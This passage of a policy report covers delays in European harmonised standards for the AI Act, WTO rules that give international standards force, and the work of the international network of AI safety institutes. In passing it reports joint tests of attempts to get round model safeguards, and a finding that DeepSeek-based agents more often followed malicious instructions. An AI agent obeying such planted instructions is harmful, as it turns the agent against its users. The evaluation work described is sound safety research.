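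Part of the delay comes from Europe's decision to write its own standards. JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the European context, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The Commission also judged that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit, because its aims and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A management standard mainly helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The Europeans therefore had a real reason to write their own standards, but they had to do without a text that already existed.

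In autumn 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in. They first paused new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October they took two more drastic steps, which they announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025):

- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for final comments.
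- A draft that passed its public enquiry would skip the formal vote. The committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, after publication.

The boards called the package exceptional and temporary. Several key people opposed it, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025), and Smith described heated arguments over working methods, participation and governance. The second step is more worrying because the European rule can give a text legal effect before anyone has acted on the objections to it. ISO and IEC skip their final vote only if a draft needs no technical changes.

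The measures sped up the work, but not enough. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC said in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision approving it appeared in the EU's Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It was then the only harmonised standard for the Act. The draft on risk management, arguably the centre of the scheme, was still open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee had meanwhile finished a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, according to a Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité.

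In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Missing technical standards were one of the stated reasons. Duties for uses such as hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products move from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gives Brussels more time and that the Act still regulates too much. In October the Commission proposed to speed up European standard-setting in general and give smaller companies a bigger part in it (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

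Outsiders have had trouble following this process. The Commission cited personal data and copyright when it told a complainant that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only with the participants themselves, according to the European Ombudsman. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026, as described in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complaint has some legal weight because the EU's top court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

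None of these standards covers frontier AI specifically. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in under a year. They took comments from about a thousand participants but held no ballot. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, although Meta refused. Following it helps a company show that it complies, but doesn't create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does.

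### How trade law gives standards force

ISO standards are voluntary, but the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade discourages governments from ignoring them. If a government regulates a product and a relevant international standard exists, Article 2.4 requires it to use the standard as a basis for its rules, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a legitimate aim, such as safety, and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless a complaining government shows otherwise.

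Peru used the first rule against the EU in a dispute over tinned fish. The EU allowed only one European species to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The EU argued that the standard should not count unless it had been adopted by consensus. In 2002 the Appellate Body rejected that argument and Peru won. So a government can be held to a standard that some countries voted against.

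A small group cannot get this advantage just by calling its text international. In 2012 Mexico argued that American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels should follow the definition in a regional agreement on dolphin conservation. The Appellate Body disagreed because the body behind that definition was not open to all WTO members. New countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them.

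A text that a few allied governments wrote in private would therefore have little force in trade law. SC 42's texts are in a stronger position because any country's standards body can join, even if few do. Experts from five countries are enough to start a project, and companies employ many of those experts. Other countries can vote on the enquiry draft, but only after most of the choices have been made. A government with no experts in the project could later have to base its own AI rules on a text it had little part in writing.

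This matters most if the standard is weak. A country that wanted stricter testing of AI in medical devices than the international standard requires would have to be ready to defend its rules in a trade dispute. It would have a decent case, since the agreement allows departures from an ineffective standard and the tinned fish ruling put the burden of proof on the complainant. The threat of a dispute is also smaller than it was, because a government that loses can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

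The agreement also covers goods but not services, so it would apply to AI in a car or an X-ray machine but probably not to a model that people use over the internet. It does not oblige any government to regulate AI. For now, trade law gives standards a good deal of force over AI in products but very little over the frontier models that most AI safety proposals address.

### The network of AI safety institutes

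Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other governments followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed that the institutes should work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

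The members wanted a common technical understanding of the risks and ways to reduce them. They planned joint research, shared testing practices and help for countries with less expertise. The network has no power to approve or ban a model, and membership does not commit a government to follow its findings. Its most useful work has been a series of joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same models and compare results.

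| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages | Small differences in how each institute set up the same test could change the score |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and AI graders did not always agree with human ones |
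| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mainly how to run such tests, since the methods were still immature |

These results are modest, and the institutes chose to study methods rather than rank models. But the finding from the first exercise is essential for any treaty that requires testing. If two honest laboratories can get different scores from the same model, a government could pass its own companies and fail a rival's without cheating. Before states can agree on a pass mark, they need to agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and who grades the answers.

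Political changes soon affected the network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The United States is not among the nine participants listed in the published reports on the second and third joint tests. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and describes fairly well the work members could still agree to do.

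China has never been a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, presenting it as the country's counterpart to the institutes, but the network tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute taking part. In September 2025 the American centre published its own evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, but Beijing has no reason to trust a safety test that its competitor designed and ran.

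### Do technical bodies avoid deadlock?

Standards bodies avoid the WTO's kind of deadlock because no single country can block a standard. Even a great power can lose, as China did in an older dispute in SC 42's parent committee. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. The United States objected that this was a trade barrier, and in 2004 China suspended the rule and took WAPI to ISO and IEC. In 2006 the national bodies rejected it in favour of an American-backed alternative. China protested about the process, but the result stood. China later required WAPI in mobile phones anyway, alongside ordinary Wi-Fi.

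A vote could settle the matter because China could accept the result, as Washington could accept the UN's scientific panel. A limit on training frontier models would run into the problem that Maggi and Morelli described, which is that outvoted countries may not comply, so ISO's voting thresholds would not make a treaty with such a limit work.

The European case points to a different weakness. No country could veto JTC 21's work, and its members share a single market and a single AI law, yet the committee delayed that law by 16 months. Part of the delay came from overload, since JTC 21 was working on ten subjects at once. But its experts were also settling questions that legislators had left open, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, and engineering skill can't answer those. Companies that will have to follow the answers have a strong incentive to send people to the meetings.

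Drafters of an AI safety agreement could reduce the problem by separating measurement from limits. Institutes can work out how to measure whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, and SC 42, where China also votes, could turn the procedure into a standard that leaves out any details too dangerous to publish. Governments should decide how much help is too much. If they pass that decision to a technical committee because they cannot agree, the committee will probably finish late.
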